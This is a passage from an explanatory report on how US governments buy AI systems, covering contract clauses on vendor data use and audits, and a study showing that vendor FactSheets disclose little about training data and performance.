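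The District of Columbia has gone further, at least on paper. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) lists the coalition among its resources and includes a FactSheet that it credits to San José's version. It also has an addendum of binding clauses, which it doesn't credit individually. The first ten have the same names and order as the requirements that the coalition's drafting group presented in January 2024, so the District very probably took those ten from the coalition.

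It then added four clauses on data, including one that bars a vendor from using District data for any purpose the contract doesn't authorize. This fills the largest gap in the coalition's clauses. The *Artificial Intelligence Terms Annex* (2026) from WMATA, Washington's transit authority, is more explicit and forbids vendors to train, test or improve AI models with the authority's data without the authority's written consent.

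The District's addendum also requires the vendor to update the FactSheet after signing, both every year and within 30 days of any substantive change. The District may end the contract if it decides that the new information makes the system unserviceable. In the earlier chatbot example, a vendor that lowered its reported Vietnamese accuracy from 81% to 65% would give the District a reason to terminate.

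Another clause, which the handbook attributes to California's guidance, must appear in every solicitation for services or information technology. It requires vendors to disclose AI, including AI they add during the contract. This could catch some features that now arrive through software updates. The handbook tells District buyers what to ask for, but it isn't evidence that any vendor has agreed to these terms.

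### Everett's terms and a vendor's terms

Everett's contract with Govstream is better evidence because the vendor signed it. The city does not credit the coalition in its AI terms, so the contract can't count as confirmed adoption. But the contract's indemnification clause covers much the same four kinds of claim as the District's. Both governments probably worked from a common source, so it is less likely that Everett wrote the clause itself.

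The terms look very different when the vendor writes them. NEOGOV sells human resources and payroll software to governments, and its *AI Addendum* covers the AI tools in those products.

| Issue | Everett's terms with Govstream | NEOGOV's addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Failure to follow the AI terms is a material breach | No separate AI breach; the main agreement's limits on liability apply |
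| Accuracy | Vendor represents that the AI is suitable for its intended use | No promise that output is accurate, complete or current |
| Indemnification | Vendor covers third-party claims over its AI services, including intellectual property | Excludes claims that AI output infringes intellectual property |
| Data | AI features must comply with the city's security policies | Output counts as customer data; customer is responsible for what it enters |
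| Audit | City may inspect relevant processes, services and documents | No audit right |

NEOGOV's addendum gives customers some protection by making the AI tools optional and committing the company to disclose them in each service. Its instruction to check AI output is also sensible. But it makes customers "solely responsible" for how they use that output and forbids them to use the tools for "impermissible purposes including employment decisions", a striking restriction from a company that sells software for managing employees. A city that let the AI help rank job applicants might itself be in breach of the contract.

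Other vendors also limit their responsibility. Granicus' *AI Functionality All Products* makes the customer responsible for impact assessments and public notices, and disclaims responsibility for the outputs of other companies' models. Tyler Technologies' *Tyler AI Studio Terms of Service* protects data more. The company needs written consent to train large language models on data that identifies the client or contains personal information, but it may keep using de-identified data indefinitely.

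The comparison is somewhat unfair to NEOGOV, because its addendum is an opening offer and Everett's exhibit is a signed contract. NEOGOV has also signed the Judicial Council of California's *Master Agreement No. MA-2026-01*, which other court bodies can join, so it is evidently willing to do business under an agreement in a large buyer's name. Its signature does not mean it gave up any of its AI terms, though. A small city that simply places an order gets the published AI terms, because NEOGOV's *Service Specifications* applies the AI addendum automatically when a customer buys or uses the tools.

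Attaching the coalition's clauses may not ensure that they prevail either. Everett's exhibit overrides conflicting license terms, while NEOGOV's addendum overrides its main agreement on AI matters. A city that signed both without reconciling them could end up paying lawyers to argue over which prevails. To avoid this, the city should have the vendor's AI addendum removed or state in the order that the city's terms come first.

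### How strict should the terms be?

Kim and Kesari want conditions that can end a vendor's business with an agency. They would require a FactSheet before a state awards or renews a contract, and would make renewal depend on demonstrated performance ("no test, no renewal"). The Open Contracting Partnership, which helps governments improve purchasing, prefers short, clear contracts that build trust to long ones devoted to shifting risk. It warns against unrealistic demands and also points out that even the strictest contract can't rule out failure. But it recommends the coalition's vendor agreement as a resource, so it doesn't oppose contract clauses as such.

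The two positions are closer than they sound. Kim and Kesari would quickly approve low-risk systems, such as a tool that summarizes meetings, and reserve the full review for high-risk ones, such as a tool that accuses people of fraud. For a high-risk system, a failed negotiation may be the best outcome. Michigan would have been better off without MiDAS than with a version whose vendor refused any independent check.

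Some demands are hard to defend even for risky systems. The District's addendum requires the vendor to cover certain third-party claims even when the District's own negligence helped cause them, and whether or not the claims have merit. A vendor could reasonably refuse to insure a customer against the customer's own mistakes, or charge a great deal for it. Asking for test results and a right to inspect records is much easier to justify, because an honest vendor should be able to provide both at a predictable cost. An agency with limited bargaining power would do better to push for these.

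A threat not to renew also works only if the agency can manage without the vendor, and Michigan could not after the MiDAS scandal. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises agencies to ask the market what is possible, run trials, check references with other governments, and choose modular systems that work with other software. This advice is mostly about buying well, but following it also makes it easier to change suppliers. The District's handbook goes further and has agencies require a transition plan from the vendor, so they know before they buy how they could leave.

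## What have vendors disclosed in practice?

Vendors have submitted far fewer FactSheets than the coalition wanted, and most of the forms contain little about training data or performance. Vendors have disclosed more about what their products are for.

### How many FactSheets are there?

In August 2025, the AI Registry had "50+" FactSheets, about a quarter of the 200 that the GovAI Coalition had wanted by March 2025. In late June 2024, the coalition celebrated 13 vendors by name and counted "40 more in the process". It asked member agencies to invite their own suppliers to the registry. If those 40 vendors had finished their forms and no others had followed, the total would have been roughly what the coalition reported 14 months later. The coalition doesn't appear to have published a count in 2026.

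The first 13 vendors included Citibot, City Detect and CivCheck, whose names suggest that they sell to local governments. None of the 13 was a big technology company.

Yet Kuehnert and colleagues write that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations use the form, citing Sharma and Adler's 2024 article. Both figures could be right, because vendors don't send every FactSheet to the registry. Under San José's manual, every bidder for an AI system fills one in, so 20 purchases with ten bidders each would produce 200 forms without adding any to the registry. Sacramento County's version doesn't mention the registry. The claim of hundreds of vendors is therefore plausible, but there seems to be no public count of these forms, and a company that "uses" the FactSheet may only have read it.

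Kuehnert and colleagues also say that vendors must now complete a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members. On its membership page, however, the GovAI Coalition only encourages companies to submit one.

### How the researchers scored the forms

The best evidence on what vendors write comes from a study by Kuehnert and two other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, with Ravit Dotan of TechBetter. They collected all 39 completed FactSheets they counted as of October 2025, including some that aren't public. (The coalition's "50+" may include unfinished forms or the separate ones for service providers.) They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. None of the vendors had more than 200 employees, and one was a single person.

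The researchers scored the forms with a rubric that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, published in 2025 for judging how open public agencies and their suppliers are about AI. Its three levels are minimal (1), partial (2) and substantive (3) disclosure. The researchers matched each subject in the rubric to the FactSheet questions most likely to produce relevant answers. For example, they judged evaluation by reading the answers on performance metrics and independent studies together. Two of them scored every form separately, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed on a score. They report that their initial scores mostly matched but don't give a rate of agreement.

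The scores measure how much a vendor wrote, not whether it was true, so a vendor that invented a test result would outscore one that admitted it had never run a test. The scorers were also experts in AI evaluation, and a purchasing officer might have learned less from the same answers.

### What the vendors wrote

Vendors did best on intended use. According to TechBetter's *New research*, Dotan's summary of the study, a form scored 3 on this subject if it named the specific tasks the system performs and the uses that are inappropriate or untested. Sixteen of the 39 forms scored 3. The clearer ones described a narrow job, such as helping staff with permits or detecting urban blight.

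The answers on training data and performance were much thinner.

| Score | Training data | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 forms, such as one whose datasets were "collected with proprietary methods" | 21 forms, such as one claiming "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | 10 forms, such as a chatbot trained on "publicly available government webpages" | 18 forms, such as one reporting 79.5% precision against a target of 90% |
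| 3 | 7 forms, such as a writing tool trained on a de-identified sample of text from free accounts | None |

(The 7 and the 18 are what remains of the 39 after subtracting the other scores.)

More than half of the vendors reported no usable performance result, but Kuehnert and colleagues are inconsistent about how many forms received the lowest score for performance. They first give 22 for training data and evaluation together, then 21 when they discuss evaluation by itself. The 21 is probably correct, because they break it down further, reporting that 18 of those forms mentioned some metric without giving a number. Their appendix confirms that no form scored a 3 but doesn't show which count is right.

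Both performance examples in the table come from makers of chatbots for office staff, so the type of product doesn't explain the difference between them. An agency can't use one vendor's claim of "high accuracy". The other vendor reported 79.5%, explained that it counted answers that were both correct and relevant to the question, and admitted that it was missing its own target. An agency could ask that vendor which questions it used, who marked the answers and what went wrong in the other fifth.

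Even the vendors that gave numbers rarely described the test behind them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which could come from 100 hard questions or ten easy ones. None of the vendors reported a test on a publicly available dataset, although the coalition's sample FactSheet, for a fictitious company called XYZ Technologies, includes one.

Other vendors answered the performance question with a business benefit. One claimed a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful for a city to know but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. Most vendors also scored 1 on governance, meaning how the company manages the risks of its AI. When asked for their responsible AI strategy, many left the field blank, supplied a broken link or said the work was still "in progress".

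These gaps also weaken the contract clauses. An agency could turn the figures in a FactSheet into contractual minimums, but in at least 21 of these 39 cases it would have no figure to use. Requiring the vendor to keep the form up to date also achieves little when the original answer was "high accuracy", because the vendor need never change that answer.

All 39 forms came from vendors that chose to submit them. These vendors may be more open than average, in which case the rest of the market is less open. But a company that wants a particular contract has more reason to answer carefully than one that wants a registry listing, and the study could easily have missed the forms such companies send directly to agencies.

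The researchers had no comparison group of vendors that sell to governments without a FactSheet, and no earlier documents from the same vendors. Agencies might not have received any of the seven good answers on training data in 2023, or the companies may always have given that information to anyone who asked. The study didn't cover the vendor agreement, so it offers no evidence on whether vendors disclose more under a signed contract.

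### Why vendors hold back

In the interviews, vendors worried that anything they wrote to a government could become public. Federal and state public records laws let anyone, including a competitor, request many government documents. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act, and "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands." Public records laws usually have exemptions for trade secrets, but a ten-person company without a lawyer may not want to rely on them.

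Vendors most wanted to protect their methods, such as the instructions they give a model or the way they fine-tune it (train an existing model further for a particular job). One said, "That's our edge." Some feared that a rival could use a detailed public description to work out how their product was built.

A third reason is that vendors sometimes lack the information. Many build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model made by another company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's maker may not tell its customers what data it used or how it licensed that data, so the vendor can't tell the city. Some vendors described themselves as integrators and put the responsibility for performance on the customer's data or prompts. Several suggested that the coalition add a checklist of common foundation models to the form, because "everyone is using GPT". This would be an easy improvement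 and would show agencies which of their products depend on the same supplier.

These reasons excuse some omissions better than others. A vendor that knows nothing about GPT-4's training data can still test its own chatbot on a few hundred questions about parking permits. Publishing the score wouldn't reveal how the chatbot works, although a low score might lose the vendor a sale. Some vendors may not have run a proper test, and others may have disliked the result. The interviews don't show how common either is, since few people would volunteer such information to a researcher.

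Vendors also face few consequences for vague answers. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition's review mainly checks that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate or technically sound. Some buyers don't want technical detail. A finance specialist at one city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem.

### One form, three purposes

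Vendors often treated the FactSheet as marketing. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw its product, and another wanted more opportunity to show how its product differed from the competition. This was reasonable, since the form feeds a searchable list of products, but it led to promotional language, such as promises to "revolutionize government operations" and a description of a chatbot as "tireless, and patient".

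In its 2024 open letter, the coalition presented the FactSheet as a source of "evidence that the system fits our needs" and is safe to use. Many agency staff also wanted such evidence, especially about training data and whether a product would keep learning from the city's data. Most of the vendors said they supported tougher evaluation because it could set good products apart and prevent sales to customers the products didn't suit.

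Both groups also described the form as a way to start a relationship. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it "felt safe in the relationship with us" and knew the questions weren't a trap.

The three purposes call for different answers to the same question. The chatbot in the earlier example gets 92% of questions right in English and 81% in Vietnamese. An agency comparing products needs the Vietnamese figure. A marketing manager would leave it out, particularly if a competitor's form claims only "high accuracy", because disclosing it would make the chatbot look like the worse product. The engineer who built the chatbot might happily explain the problem in a meeting with a customer willing to help fix it, but not in a document that any competitor can read.

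Kuehnert and colleagues still think agencies should use the FactSheet to start a conversation, and that even a poor answer can suggest the next question. One vendor wrote that poor operating conditions "totally depend on the use case", so the agency can describe its own use and ask again. Another said it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", so the agency can ask who reviews what and how often reviewers overrule the system. In her summary, Dotan advises agencies not to expect everything at once, especially from small companies, and advises vendors to write enough to prove that they could hold a serious conversation later.

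This is sensible advice for an agency with time and someone qualified to ask the questions. It is harder to follow in a competitive purchase, where staff generally have to treat all bidders alike and can't coach one toward a better answer. Spoken explanations are harder to compare and aren't binding unless the contract includes them, so an agency should get the important answers in writing before it signs.

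The researchers have less evidence for this advice than for their scores. They didn't follow any purchase to see whether follow-up questions brought out better information. Their interviewees, recruited partly through coalition contacts, were already active in the coalition and so likely to believe in working together. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition, attended its regular meetings, worked with its leaders and presented early findings at a workshop during one of its summits. This involvement doesn't seem to have softened the scores, which are hardly flattering to the coalition, but it could have made the researchers more hopeful about what the form can still do.

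### A stamp of approval

Agencies that can't judge technical answers often look for a certificate instead. SOC 2 reports and ISO standards cover security and general management, but agencies have no comparable certificate for a model's bias or its suitability for a particular job. The researchers asked their interviewees about a possible "GovAI Stamp of Approval", a badge with several levels, based on a score for the quality of a vendor's FactSheet. Higher levels would bring better rewards, such as a preferred place in the marketplace.

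Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certification solely on FactSheets, and their results make a good case for this. A badge for a well-written form would reward companies that write well, and busy buyers would probably take it as approval of the product. They recommend combining the form with independent audits, trials in a test environment and direct testing of the system. They also suggest that agencies share their experiences as customers, which the coalition had planned for its registry from the start.

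The coalition doesn't appear to have launched a certification since. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* assigns its Industry Relations Committee to help vendors document their products, but doesn't mention certifying them. The coalition's summit, scheduled for December 9 and 10, 2026, has sessions on AI agents, data centers and cooperative purchasing, but none specifically on the FactSheet or vendor certification. The coalition may still be working on a certification in its committees, or it may have taken the researchers' advice and dropped the idea.

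In March 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to create certification standards for AI vendors, according to *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The order covers companies anywhere in the country that want to sell to California's state agencies, but it doesn't require those agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. If the standards involve real testing, cities could ask vendors for the test results at little extra cost.

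CAI's *New York counties navigate AI adoption with the GovAI Trustmark dashboard* describes a website, fully launched in May 2026, where county officials rate AI tools on a weighted scale and read one another's evaluations. A county that has used a chatbot for a year can report how often it was wrong, even if the vendor left the error rate blank. CAI helped build the site, so its praise is weak evidence, and there is no sign that the GovAI Coalition is involved, despite the name.
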